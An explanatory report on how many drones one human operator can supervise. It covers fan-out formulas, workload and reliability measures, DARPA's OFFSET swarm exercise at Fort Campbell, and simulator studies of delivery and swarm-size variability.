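# One operator, many drones: how well human and AI command of drone swarms works, and how reliable it is

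## What it means to command a swarm, and how performance is measured

A drone is an aircraft, ground vehicle or boat with no crew on board. Even the smallest military drone can need up to six people to control and maintain it, according to *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, a 2026 Straits Times article that first appeared in The Economist. Armed forces, police forces, delivery firms and building inspectors would like one person to run many drones instead. Software makes this possible by handling moment-to-moment control and, in newer systems, part of the planning. The operator, the person who directs the drones, sets goals and deals with exceptions, an arrangement engineers call supervisory control. Whether it works depends on how much attention the drones need from one person and how often they fail, singly or together.

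### Four arrangements that share one name

Strictly speaking, a swarm is a group of drones that exchange information and adjust to one another while carrying out a shared task. Journalists, manufacturers and officers use the word far more loosely, for at least four arrangements that can look identical from the ground. These are easiest to tell apart by what happens when one drone drops out.

Drones on pre-programmed paths leave the gap open, because each one flies the route that planners wrote before take-off. Drone light shows work entirely this way, according to *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* (2026), a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI. *Drone Swarms* (2026), an opinion piece in the Ukrainian military outlet Militarnyi, applies the same test to Russia's mass attacks and describes a hundred drones launched together along fixed routes as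 a large salvo rather than a swarm. Planners can also synchronise the routes so that the drones seem to cooperate, but all of that coordination is worked out before take-off.

In multi-drone control, one person runs several drones from one interface, whether or not the drones coordinate among themselves. If a gap opens among the drones, the operator has to notice and fill it. RUSI thinks most of what is now called swarming is multi-drone control, and prefers the label "Single Operator, Multi-Platform".

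A fixed rule can divide targets among weapons without a person. Britain's Brimstone anti-tank missile, in service for more than 20 years, can fly in salvoes in which the first missile takes the highest-priority target, the second takes the next, and so on. Russia's V2U attack drone follows a similar rule, and the colour of each drone's wings marks its place in the order. A drone that detects a miss by the one ahead takes over that target.

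Drones that coordinate exchange messages to decide which drone does what. The head of the American company Auterion says that its Nemyx software keeps a group synchronised, so that if one drone is lost, another automatically takes over its target. Militarnyi credits the Ukrainian firm Swarmer with elements of the same behaviour, though only in small groups. War on the Rocks, a defence publication, describes coordination through chains of squad leaders, through voting or auctions among the drones, and through behaviour that emerges as each drone reacts to the others. Fully decentralised groups can find very good solutions, but they may need many rounds of messages, which take time. They are also hard to predict. UNIDIR's *Swarm Robotics* (2020), a study from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, found no general method for working out what group behaviour a given set of individual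 rules will produce.

### From order to flight and back

An order passes through roughly the same steps whatever the arrangement. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates each step with a simulator in which one pilot supervises a fleet of drones inspecting buildings.

1. The operator gives an order. The pilot loads the outlines of the buildings, with the points to photograph, and starts the mission.
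2. Software or a person divides the order into tasks. The test mission covered five buildings, which came to 18 surfaces and 532 inspection points.
3. Each task goes to a drone. Every drone ranks the unfinished surfaces by distance and takes the closest one with the fewest drones already on it. The drones choose one after another, which reduces conflicts between their routes.
4. The drones fly. Each one searches for a clear path through a grid of 2.5-metre cells, then moves from point to point taking pictures.
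5. The drones report. Positions, progress and warnings appear on a three-dimensional model that the pilot sees through a headset, on a flat map and on a status board.
6. The operator intervenes. When a drone's position becomes uncertain by more than a metre, its autopilot halts and the drone waits. The pilot can fly it by hand or draw a new route while the others carry on.

UNIDIR groups these steps under three headings: command (what orders people give), control (how the system distributes the tasks) and coordination (how the drones carry them out together). Only command has to involve a person. The institute argues that steering individual drones in a large swarm is impossible and would defeat the purpose of using a swarm, so human involvement has to shift to the group as a whole.

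How much the operator delegates depends on the form of the order. Saffre, Hildmann and Karvonen (2021), in *The Design Challenges of Drone Swarm Control*, distinguish direct from indirect control. In direct control, a person pilots one leader and the other drones keep formation around it. In indirect control, the person might mark an area on a digital map and leave the group to patrol it. They judge direct control better over short periods and indirect control better for goals that last hours or days. OFFSET, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, used pre-built group behaviours called plays. Chung (2021), in *OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET)*, explains that a mission consists of plays, a play of simpler behaviours, and a behaviour of algorithms. For the play "surveil area", the operator outlines the area on the map, chooses the drones and specifies what they should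 do at the end, and software works out the rest.

An AI planner can be used at several of these points. It can turn an order in ordinary language into tasks and assign them to drones in a mixed fleet; engineers call a planner that does this an orchestrator. It can also sort incoming reports or propose a remedy when a drone is in trouble. The operator can check the whole plan before launch, approve each assignment, or watch the result and step in if needed.

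The last two of those options match a distinction common in the debate on armed drones. A system with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before it acts, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. Saffre and colleagues use the older terms management by consent and management by exception, and cite research in which operators performed better under management by exception. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) tested a version of management by exception with simulated strike drones. The computer armed and fired by itself once the rules of engagement allowed, and the operator had 30 seconds to veto each action.

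Such a veto is useful only if the operator has time to examine each strike. If judging one strike takes ten seconds, an operator can examine three in a 30-second window, so when four windows open at once, the fourth strike goes ahead unexamined. With a human in the loop, who must approve each strike, the fourth drone would circle and wait. Adding drones therefore slows a system that needs approval and leaves more strikes unsupervised in one that relies on a veto. Both problems depend on how many drones a person can attend to.

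### Fan-out: how many drones one person can keep busy

The usual estimate of that number is called fan-out. It needs two quantities. Neglect time is how long a drone performs acceptably without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to bring it back to acceptable performance. Each drone runs through a cycle made up of the two and occupies the operator only for the interaction, so the number of drones that fit into one cycle is

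fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

A drone that can go 9 minutes without attention and then needs 1 minute of the operator's time gives a fan-out of 10. The operator spends 1 minute on each of 10 drones and returns to the first just as its 9 minutes run out.

That timetable keeps the operator busy all the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once people were busy more than 70% of the time. At that limit, an operator could control seven drones of the same type.

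Their own objection to the formula is that drones also wait. Two may need help at once, so that one has to queue. Or the operator may not realise that a drone is in difficulty, which they call a loss of situation awareness. Both kinds of waiting lengthen the interaction, and the formula becomes

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

In the example, one minute of waiting cuts the result from 10 to 5.5 (9/2 + 1). The paper offers this as a more realistic upper limit, not a forecast of what a particular person will manage.

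To measure the waits, the researchers had 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, each supervise four simulated drones attacking air defences. Queuing added an average of 35 seconds, and problems the operator hadn't noticed added 264. Adding these delays to the formula for the busier of two scenarios cut predicted capacity by between 36% and 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was smallest with the automatic firing and 30-second veto.

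More help from the software did not always reduce waiting, however. One version flagged upcoming busy periods and recommended schedule changes, and its users focused so much on perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the ranking of the versions is weak evidence, but the finding that unnoticed problems do more harm than queuing is based on all twelve participants.

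Neglect time is also hard to measure. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, first tried to measure it without a user, by giving a simulated robot a random goal and timing it until it arrived or got stuck. The results were consistently too high because real users redirected robots early when they saw obstacles ahead, and set short goals when they did not trust the robots with long ones. They switched to activity time, the average time a robot makes progress after a command, and divided that by interaction time.

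How long a robot runs unattended depends partly on the person watching it. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found that novices stepped in significantly earlier than intermediate or experienced users, who gave the robot more time to resolve problems itself. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) builds this into the model by splitting neglect time into how long the robot can manage alone and how long the operator believes it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and the more the operator misjudges that ability, the further actual fan-out falls below the limit. In that study, the two most common older models both overestimated fan-out.

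Average workload is also an incomplete measure of the demands on an operator, who can be idle for most of an hour and still face three emergencies in one minute. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on training robots with occasional human help, estimates from single-robot timings that ten robots would occupy one shared operator for only 9% to 31% of the time, depending on the task. It cautions that such averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

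For swarms, the formula's most serious gap is that it assumes interchangeable drones on independent tasks, each needing its own share of attention. An operator may need only one interaction to send a play to forty drones. This is how a single swarm commander in OFFSET could direct more than 100 robots, which per-drone arithmetic would hardly allow. RUSI contrasts the 100 possible today with a 2007 study that put the ceiling at five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy. Better hardware and software explain much of the difference, but the operator of 100 drones is probably also doing a different job from the one the earlier researchers had in mind.

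Across three experiments, Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that commanding robots in groups is necessary at large scale but reduces how well the operator can observe and direct any one robot. *Defining the Swarm*, from JAPCC, a military research centre linked to NATO, describes systems that let a person operate the swarm as a whole but may not let them control a single member.

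### Workload and awareness

Fan-out calculations measure attention in time. Workload is the demand a task places on a person's attention, senses and effort. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, body sensors such as heart-rate monitors, or models that add up the demands of each task. The crudest such model is the share of time the operator is busy.

Xu and colleagues used the Bedford scale, an aviation questionnaire in which a pilot answers yes-or-no questions about spare mental capacity to reach a rating from 1 to 10. They also measured situation awareness in two ways. In one, pilots rated their available attention, their understanding and the demand of the task, and the score was the sum of the first two minus the third. In the other, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked the pilots what was going on. For questions with several correct items, the score is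 the number of items that appear in both the pilot's answer and the correct answer, divided by the number that appear in either. If drones are working on buildings A and B and the pilot names A and C, the score is one third.

Their study also tested the fan-out formula. They estimated from preliminary runs that each drone would need attention every 263 seconds, for 24.8 seconds on average, which gives a fan-out of 10.6, or about seven at the 70% limit. Six experienced drone pilots then flew seven-minute missions with 5, 10 and 15 drones.

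| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Points inspected in total (by multiplication) | 198 | 382 | 482 |
| Awareness of drone status and safety (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Bedford workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |

Output per drone held steady up to ten drones and fell at fifteen, near the limit calculated from the formula. But the mission had only 532 points to inspect, and fifteen drones covered about 90% of them, so part of the fall may have come from drones running out of work, which Olsen and Wood call task saturation.

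The pilots' awareness of the state of their fleet dropped sharply between five and ten drones, while output per drone barely changed. Judged only by the number of photographs, ten drones would have looked like a success. The pilots adapted by leaving more to the autopilot and responding to alarms. Most of the professionals considered five drones realistic outside a simulator. The exact values mean little because only six people took part and their scores varied widely, but the drop matches the pilots' own accounts of losing detail in larger fleets.

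### Reliability of a group

The number of alarms depends on how often drones fail, and in a large group even rare failures add up. Suppose that each of 100 drones independently has a 2% chance of needing attention in any ten minutes. The operator should expect 100 × 0.02 = 2 alarms in that time. The chance of no alarms is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one is about 87%. Five or more would come in only about one period in twenty, so one person can cope if each alarm takes a minute to handle.

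All of this assumes that the drones fail independently. A common-cause failure is a single fault, such as a lost network or a wrong setting, that disables many drones at once. Suppose the same 100 drones each have the same 2% risk, but half of that risk comes from a shared radio network that has a 1% chance of going down. The expected number of calls is still two. The chance of at least one call falls to about 64%, so day-to-day operation seems calmer. But in one ten-minute period out of 100, every drone needs help at the same moment, which would practically never happen if failures were independent. At a minute per drone, the last one would wait more than an hour and a half, longer than most small drones can stay in the air.

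No operator can work through such a queue, so the drones need a fallback of their own, such as holding position, landing or flying home. The fallback can be a common cause of failure, since a wrong return height loaded into one drone is usually loaded into all. Coordination lets a group absorb the loss of single drones, but it also often relies on a network that all of them share. Electronic warfare, the jamming or deception of radio links and satellite navigation, targets such shared dependencies.

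A fault can also spread from one drone to the next. The Straits Times reports that if a V2U loses sight of the drone ahead of it, it risks moving ahead of its place in line and leading the drones behind it to follow.

Testing for rare group failures takes many more runs than most demonstrations include. If a swarm completes 30 missions without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 9.5%, meaning that a swarm with that failure rate would still have a 5% chance of completing all 30. The bound is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

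A larger swarm does not add trials of the shared network. Thirty missions with 100 drones each include 3,000 individual flights, which provide plenty of evidence about motors and batteries, but only 30 trials of the network. The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble later use, so thirty missions flown on one calm afternoon, without jamming, give no such bound for a windy night at the front.

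Claims about swarms therefore mean little without the answers to six questions:

- How many drones did one person direct at the same time? Drones on standby, or in a simulator, do not count towards that number.
- What was the task? Circling over an area takes less judgement than searching a building or choosing a target.
- What communications linked the drones to each other and to the operator, and what did the drones do when a link failed?
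- What opposition did they meet, whether weather, jamming, gunfire or none at all?
- Who measured the result? A manufacturer, a customer and an outside investigator have different reasons to look for faults.
- What counted as failure? A drone that stops and waits for its pilot has behaved safely, but it has also stopped working.

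## DARPA OFFSET: one person and more than 100 robots

The best-documented field test of one person commanding a large swarm took place in November 2021, in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. It was the final exercise of OFFSET, the DARPA programme that built its missions out of plays. The long-term aim was for a single operator to command up to 250 air and ground robots. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*

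The exercise is almost five years old, and its drones and software are dated, but nobody appears to have published a field study of comparable size since. *Auto-HSI* (2026), for instance, had three operators steer 50 robots through narrow gaps and towards goals, but the robots were simulated.

### Cheap robots and a virtual sand table

Two teams brought swarms to Fort Campbell. Adams and her co-authors belonged to CCAST (Command and Control of Aggregate Swarm Tactics), which the defence contractor Raytheon BBN led together with Oregon State University and the company SIFT. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) lists 139 multirotor drones and 44 ground robots in the team's fleet, all commercial models costing $750 to $3,900 each. The low prices made a large fleet affordable but ruled out sensors good enough for the drones to detect and avoid one another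 quickly. Outdoors, the robots relied on satellite positioning, which could be wrong by up to five metres, although each robot was less than half a metre across.

A central program called the dispatcher connected the commander to the robots over an LTE network, the technology used by 4G phones. Each robot sent its position and anything it had found to the dispatcher, which relayed this to the other robots and the commander. Central software assigned the tasks, and each robot planned its own route.

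The other team, led by Northrop Grumman, left more of the task allocation to the robots. *Command and Control of a Large Scale Swarm Using Natural Human Interfaces* (Williamson, Taranta and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team's operator ordered a play by sketching a symbol on a map. A server broke the play into simple actions, and the robots bid for them.

CCAST's swarm commander worked in a room with no view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset. The headset showed a three-dimensional model of the town, which the team called a sand table. The commander could turn the model, enlarge it or move down among the buildings, and could point a hand controller at a robot to see its battery level, radio link, current task and planned route. Panels to either side listed the plays in progress and the hazards found so far, and a synthetic voice announced any play that failed.

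Most missions began with a plan that the team had written beforehand and could test in a simulator. Each virtual button launched a group of plays, so one press could send drones to survey a whole side of the town. Once the first phase had gathered enough information, the drones would go after a particular target in a later phase. For situations the plan didn't cover, the commander put together a new play by hand.

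### One order, from the commander to the drones

The most common order was to survey a building. The commander pointed at the building on the sand table, opened a menu and chose the play. The commander could name particular drones, but it was quicker to leave the choice to the dispatcher, which assigned the closest free drones with the right cameras. The play needed four drones with forward-facing cameras for the walls and one with a downward-facing camera for the roof.

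Each drone took off, climbed to a random height between 25 and 50 metres and searched for a route clear of buildings and other drones. If it found none, it hovered and kept searching until it found one or its battery ran low. The commander could "nudge" a stuck drone, moving it up slightly in case it could find a route from there, or cancel its task.

At the building, the drones came down, sometimes to about five metres above the ground, and looked for AprilTags, printed square codes that a camera can read easily. DARPA (2020) describes the tags as stand-ins for items of interest and hazards. At Fort Campbell, these included entrances, civilians, explosives, enemy fighters and coded messages. The software looked up each tag's meaning and put the matching icon on the sand table. Some tags came with a Bluetooth transmitter that could "neutralise" a robot within range, which then had to abandon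 its task until someone revived it. Drones that had finished flew back to where they had started.

The drones' batteries lasted only 10 to 20 minutes, while a shift could last three and a half hours. CCAST therefore let drones hand over their tasks automatically. If a task could be interrupted, the drone left it and flew home while the dispatcher sent a replacement. Otherwise it stayed until the replacement arrived. People still changed the batteries by hand, though a machine might have taken over that job too. According to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight*, Sentien Robotics used the same exercise to demonstrate a carrier that launches, recovers and charges up to 80 drones.

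### Measuring the commanders

CCAST completed 20 shifts during the exercise, and the researchers collected workload data in 12 of them. Two people took turns as commander. Both had helped develop the system, had worked on the project since 2017 and spent three to eight hours a week using the interface. Rain forced four of the 12 shifts into a hotel conference room, with virtual robots only. The other eight took place at the mock town, most with both real and virtual robots. The commander gave orders to both kinds in the same way on the sand table.

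The commanders wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that recorded the speed, volume and pitch of their speech. A meter on the table measured noise. Neural networks used these signals to estimate four components of workload: cognitive, auditory, speech and physical. Estimating the fifth, visual workload, would have required an eye tracker, which does not fit under the headset, so the researchers used an average from an earlier model of a person supervising a single aircraft. They did the same for speech workload in shifts with missing microphone data.

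Every five seconds the algorithm added up the components and scaled the result:

workload = 100 × (measured components + averages for missing components) / 70.4

The divisor is the highest total in the earlier model. A score of 25 or less meant underload, and 60 or more meant overload.

This produced 12,181 usable estimates, of which 377 (3.1%) fell into overload and none fell into underload. The paper gives the overload share as 3.2%, but that figure is 377 divided by the 11,804 normal estimates rather than by all usable estimates.

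In their abstract, however, Adams and colleagues write that the commander's workload crossed the overload threshold "frequently". The two statements are compatible because one refers to how often overload occurred and the other to how long it lasted. Workload estimates were made every five seconds, and those above the threshold add up to about 31 minutes out of 17 hours. The overload came in short bursts across eight of the twelve shifts, the longest lasting 4 minutes and 15 seconds. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* quotes Adams as saying that the crossings were frequent, "but just for a few minutes at a time".

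The 17-hour average includes periods when the commander had little to do, such as waiting for a mission to start. The paper's counts vary widely between shifts. The robot numbers below include all robots on hand, not all of which moved.

| Shift (November 2021) | Commander | Real robots | Virtual robots | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 13:00 (hotel) | 1 | 0 | 80 | 0.9% |
| 11th, 15:00 (hotel) | 1 | 0 | 26 | 9.5% |
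| 11th, 16:30 (hotel) | 2 | 0 | 26 | 0% |
| 11th, 18:00 (hotel) | 1 | 0 | up to 93 | 0% |
| 12th, 08:30 | 2 | 55 | 25 | 3.3% |
| 13th, 14:30 | 1 | 74 | 20 | 2.2% |
| 14th, 08:00 | 1 | 93 | up to 118 | 0.5% |
| 16th, 10:00 | 2 | 91 | 30 | 7.7% |
| 17th, 12:00 | 2 | 118 planned, later 81 | up to 125 | 6.1% |
| 17th, 14:00 | 1 | 31 | 0 | 0% |
| 18th, 10:00 | 2 | 27 | 0 | 2.3% |
| 18th, 13:30 | both (only 1 measured) | 140 | 50 | 0% |

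The number of robots does not explain these differences. The highest share of overload came from an hour in the hotel with 26 virtual robots. The shift with the most real robots had no overload, although two commanders divided the work during that shift.

### What overloaded them

Starting a prepared plan, or "play", caused hardly any workload. In Oregon State University's podcast interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams says that workload rose while a commander adjusted a play and dropped sharply once the commander had sent it.

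Choosing robots one by one was much harder. One commander felt "red lined" whenever the dispatcher's automatic choice could not be trusted. The dispatcher did not distinguish between real and virtual robots, so when only virtual drones were supposed to fly, the commander had to pick them out of the launch area individually. A mistake could have launched a real drone next to the safety crew.

Load also rose when a commander lost track of the state of the swarm. On 16 November, senior visitors came to watch, and the team planned to launch all 91 real robots at once. The commander rated their stress at seven out of seven before the start. During the visitors' 35-minute stay, 16% of the estimates were in overload. The highest score of the exercise, 70.2, came seven minutes in, when the commander was trying to work out which drones were still blocked over the launch area and whether returning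 ones had finished their tasks or been neutralised. A later burst of more than three and a half minutes came when the commander was working out how many robots were still active and how many needed new batteries.

The longest burst came the next day, when network faults kept the commander building plays and trying to send them. Colleagues also added to the load. Both commanders said it took effort to answer people outside the headset, who asked for information or new tasks, and then reorient themselves in the virtual town.

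The commander could task dozens of robots with one play and little effort, but had to deal with robots one at a time when a drone was blocked or its status was unclear. CCAST's capacity therefore depended more on how often these problems occurred than on the size of the fleet.

### What failed in the field

The system was designed to tolerate the loss of individual robots. The network needed a clear line of sight to its base station, so robots lost contact behind buildings and trees and had no link indoors. They continued their tasks while disconnected, but the commander saw old information about them.

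Failures of the whole network were worse, and they are a clear case of common-cause failure. On 17 November the LTE system had problems for an hour and a half and needed several restarts, each of which meant restarting the dispatcher and every robot too. The software behind the sand table also crashed. At 13:31 the commander finally launched a plan, on a day when gusts reached 28 miles per hour, stronger than the team had ever flown in. Almost immediately, some of the oldest drones began to fall out of the sky. The team mainly suspected that the wind had tilted them beyond their configured limits. A separate fault kept position data from reaching the headset, so the commander could not begin sending the drones home until 13:37.

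At other times the position data arrived at least half a minute late, but the team kept sending orders. "We were flying blind," one commander said afterwards. On the last day the network had to be restarted again, and when a commander ordered five drones to take off, only one did.

Drone traffic was a problem even when the network worked. DARPA had deliberately kept the launch area small. Before the exercise, Brown and Adams calculated that it would hold 206 vehicles with the team's safety distances, and 240 only if the team ignored them. They then simulated launches 20 times for each combination of spacing, layout and number of waves. Wider spacing reduced the total time drones spent blocked, as did launching in two or three waves, but too many waves could increase congestion again.

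The simulations also showed that the number of blockages can fall as congestion gets worse. With only two metres between drones, the model of Fort Campbell produced the fewest blockages but the longest total blocked time. A drone stuck over the launch area counts as one blockage however long it stays there, while a drone that gets away can run into several more. Brown and Adams therefore prefer to measure total blocked time.

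Most blockages in the field on 16 November were short. In the first hour, 241 lasted a minute or less, including 195 that lasted under 30 seconds, and very few lasted longer. Their timing correlated well (0.82) with a simulation of the same plan. The main difference arose because the simulator did not include the enemy. It predicted a traffic jam at one heavily defended building, but the tags there neutralised the real drones before a jam could form.

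The tags disabled so many robots that the organisers added a "mobile medic", a person who walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device and revived the drones. For safety, the medic could start only after most of the drones had landed. On 16 November, most were back on the ground within 15 minutes of the first launch.

Other robots never took part. The fleet had 183 vehicles instead of the planned 250. On 16 November, the team put all its effort into launching as many robots as possible, and 74 of the 91 real robots on hand left the launch area while the visitors were there.

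### How far the "Yes!" holds

The measurements support the conclusion that a trained developer could direct several dozen real robots, plus virtual ones, for hours without staying overloaded for more than a few minutes. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* makes a broader claim, answering "Absolutely" to the question of whether one person can supervise such a swarm.

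In the measured shifts with a single commander, the vehicle count passed 100 only when virtual robots were included, although Adams says in the interview that the team deployed more than a hundred vehicles simultaneously. On 16 November, the count was 103 different vehicles, including virtual ones. The 118 real robots planned for the following day never operated together, and the 140 on the last day had two commanders. Virtual robots do add to the commander's work, as the trouble with picking them out showed. But they never get in each other's way or fall out of the sky, so they cause fewer of the exceptions that overloaded the commanders.

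"A single human" means that only one person sent orders to the robots. Safety spotters watched the area, a crew changed batteries, and others looked after the dispatcher and the network. One team member was responsible for deciding which plans and plays the commander should issue, down to which building to survey. CCAST showed that one person can operate the controls of a large swarm with help deciding what it should do.

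Two commanders are too few to show how other people would cope, especially as both had inside knowledge of the system. The second commander was overloaded in 4.8% of the estimates and the first in 1.7%, but the second also worked on the visitors' day and had the worst network problems, so the gap may have little to do with differences between the commanders. Larger samples are feasible. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) reports heart rate and skin response recordings from 18 volunteers in a human-swarm experiment.

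Adams and colleagues also write that the commanders completed their missions successfully, but they don't report how many tags were found or how many targets were secured. Without those counts, readers can't tell whether the commanders missed anything during the minutes of overload.

The workload scores have errors in both directions. The researchers call the modelled visual component a clear limitation. It is a constant, so it cannot rise in a busy moment, although keeping track of a swarm is largely visual work. The average score while the visitors were watching was 54.9, close enough to the threshold that five more points of visual load would have put about half of the estimates in overload. Stress pushed the scores up by raising heart rate and breathing, which the algorithm counted as physical effort even though the person was hardly moving. The noise meter failed at some point in every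 shift, and the researchers filled the gaps with random values drawn around its average. The networks and the threshold came from earlier work on a laboratory task that resembled supervising one remotely piloted aircraft.

The researcher asked the commanders to rate their own load about every ten minutes. Their ratings averaged 33 out of 100, compared with 47 for the algorithm. This supports the claim that the load was bearable, but on 17 November the only rating due at a moment of high estimated load was missed because of the distraction. The scores are convincing evidence of when the load rose, since the peaks line up with known events, but much weaker evidence of how close the commanders came to their limits.

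The tags made the task easier than a real mission would be. A robot either read a tag or did not, and a table gave the tag's meaning, so the commanders at Fort Campbell never had to judge from an image whether someone was a fighter or a civilian. The authors expect that recognising real objects would bring false identifications and degrees of confidence, and could increase the commander's workload. Live video might help with checking, but they expect even a few feeds to add to the workload. In earlier exercises, picture quality and bandwidth were too low for outdoor use.

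The papers mention no jamming either, and the network failed for hours without anyone attacking it. Adams points out that commercial operators would have better communications than CCAST did. That is a fair point about parcel delivery or firefighting, but an army at war would have to expect worse communications than CCAST had.

Her claims in the Oregon State University interview are more cautious than the headlines. She calls the results a first step towards the data regulators would need, and stresses that the flights took place in military airspace. She says delivery companies would like one person to be responsible for 100 or more drones.

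## Simulator studies: delivery pilots, police searches and changing swarm size

Simulators let researchers test that ambition without flying large numbers of drones over a city. Researchers can have a pilot repeat the same shift with a different number of drones, send a crewed aircraft towards the fleet at a chosen moment, or pause the simulation and ask the pilot what is happening. But simulated drones have only the faults that someone has programmed.

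### Delivery pilots with about 30 drones, then 76

In *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024) studied six pilots from Wing, a drone-delivery company whose pilots already supervise several drones at a time. The pilots worked two simulated one-hour shifts around Dallas and Fort Worth. In the first, three pilots had 10 launch sites and three had 24, with about 30 drones in the air in either case. In the second, all six had 24 launch sites and an average of 76 drones.

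Each shift had six ten-minute blocks, always in the same order. Three quiet blocks alternated with three eventful ones, which brought first one approaching crewed aircraft, then two, and finally bad weather. The pilots had few decisions to make because Wing's software assigns orders and flies the deliveries. They could pause the system, which stops further departures while drones already in the air finish their trips. Wing pilots can also order drones to land immediately, but they rarely do, and the researchers left out that option. They designed the aircraft encounters so that pilots should watch without pausing. The bad weather called for a pause until the end of the shift.

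As in OFFSET, the researchers estimated workload from body sensors and counted scores of 60 or more out of 100 as overload. This time the pilots also wore eye-tracking glasses and muscle sensors on their forearms.

| | 10 sites, 27 drones | 24 sites, 31 drones | 24 sites, 76 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload estimated from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload rated by the pilots | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
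| Awareness questions answered correctly | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |
| Share of glances at the crewed-aircraft display | 44% | 45% | 54% |
| Share of glances at the drone display | 25% | 21% | 19% |

The estimated workload never came near overload, and it occasionally dropped below 20, the threshold for underload. The pilots' own ratings were close to the bottom of the scale. They rated seven kinds of effort from 1 to 7, and the researchers expressed the total as a percentage of the maximum, 49, so the lowest possible score was 14.3.

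A computer model had predicted something very different. The standard version of the model adds the same workload for every extra drone, which the researchers thought unrealistic for drones that mostly look after themselves. They assumed instead that people scan a busy display efficiently, so that workload grows with the logarithm of the number of drones:

workload = a × (1 + 0.5 × ln n)

Here a is the workload of monitoring one drone and n is the number of drones. Going from 29 drones to 76 adds 18% to the monitoring load, whereas the standard version would multiply it by 2.6. Even with this slower growth, the model predicted average scores of 78 for the smaller fleets and 92 for the larger one, about three times what the sensors measured.

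The eye tracking suggests why fleet size mattered so little. The pilots spent 57% of their recorded viewing time on the display of crewed aircraft and only 19% on the drones. Their main job was to spot aircraft that might force them to pause deliveries, and the difficulty of that job depends on the traffic around the drones. They also clicked less with the larger fleet, averaging 206 clicks per shift compared with 263.

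The awareness scores are less impressive than they look because most of the questions were easy. For one, pilots had to identify the nearby aircraft that was behaving most erratically, and in the quiet blocks the researchers accepted any aircraft on the display. The other two were about whether the pilot expected to change the system's status soon, and the right answer was almost always "no".

The pilots did much worse with the bad weather, the only event that required them to act. The new weather report replaced the old one as a line of text, without an alarm. About two minutes later, four of the six pilots in their first shift gave a wrong answer, generally because they had not paused the deliveries. Three were still wrong more than five minutes after the change. The pilots made these seven errors on twelve questions, and only one error on the other 96 questions in the first shifts. They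 were not using their normal weather tools, and the first two pilots had not been told when to expect the report, so real shifts may go better. The pilots made mistakes less often in their second shift, which the researchers attributed to practice.

Practice may also have affected the comparison between fleets, because the larger fleet always came second, when the pilots knew what kinds of events to expect. Workload had fallen from one quiet block to the next during the first shift, so familiarity could have hidden a modest effect of the extra drones. The number of drones also differed between the two weeks of testing, averaging 90 in the first and 62 in the second, and the team never found out why. Workload was similar in both weeks, which is some evidence that fleet size had little effect.

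The results from Adams and colleagues support the claim that a trained pilot can oversee 60 to 90 highly automated drones for an hour without strain if the drones need no individual help. None of the six blocks included a drone fault. Adams and colleagues also write that their results "debunk" the theory that more drones harm a pilot's performance, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from six pilots in a simulator. Wing supplied the simulator, the pilots and some of the staff who ran the trials. The team planned a second phase that would vary the size and geography of the area, among other factors it expected to matter more than the number of drones.

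### When the number of drones changes

The number of drones in a delivery shift stays fairly steady once it has built up, but in other operations it can change abruptly as drones fail, leave to recharge or arrive as reinforcements. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) examined whether the number of drones a person has just been watching affects how demanding the current number feels.

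In two studies, 34 people recruited online watched seven-second clips of drones in four colours flocking across a map. A few seconds into each clip one drone vanished, and participants had to name its colour and then rate their workload from 1 to 7. In the first study, 16 people watched between 4 and 20 drones, and the number stayed the same or changed by two from one clip to the next. In the second, 18 people watched between 8 and 24 drones, and the number changed by up to 16 between clips.

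The researchers expected workload to stay high for a while after the number of drones fell. They also expected people to find a given number of drones easier to handle after a gradual rise than after a jump, and larger jumps to push workload further from its usual level for that number.

The first two effects held for small changes in swarm size. A person watching ten drones tended to report more effort if the previous clip had shown twelve than if it had shown eight. When the number changed by four, the effect of a gradual rise remained, but the after-effect of a larger swarm was already weakening. Accuracy showed no clear pattern with changes this small.

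When the swarm grew or shrank by eight drones at a time, accuracy fell after every increase and improved after every decrease, but workload ratings no longer depended on the direction of the change. A supervisor who relied on operators to say when they were struggling would have reacted to the small changes, which did not affect accuracy, and missed the large ones that did.

Hunt and colleagues say this supports their third hypothesis, arguing that a large change startles people and resets their sense of effort. But they originally predicted that workload would move further from its usual level after larger jumps, and the ratings moved closer to it. A mental reset could explain the result but would need its own test. The comments fit the idea of a shock better than the ratings do, since several participants described large increases as stressful or disorienting.

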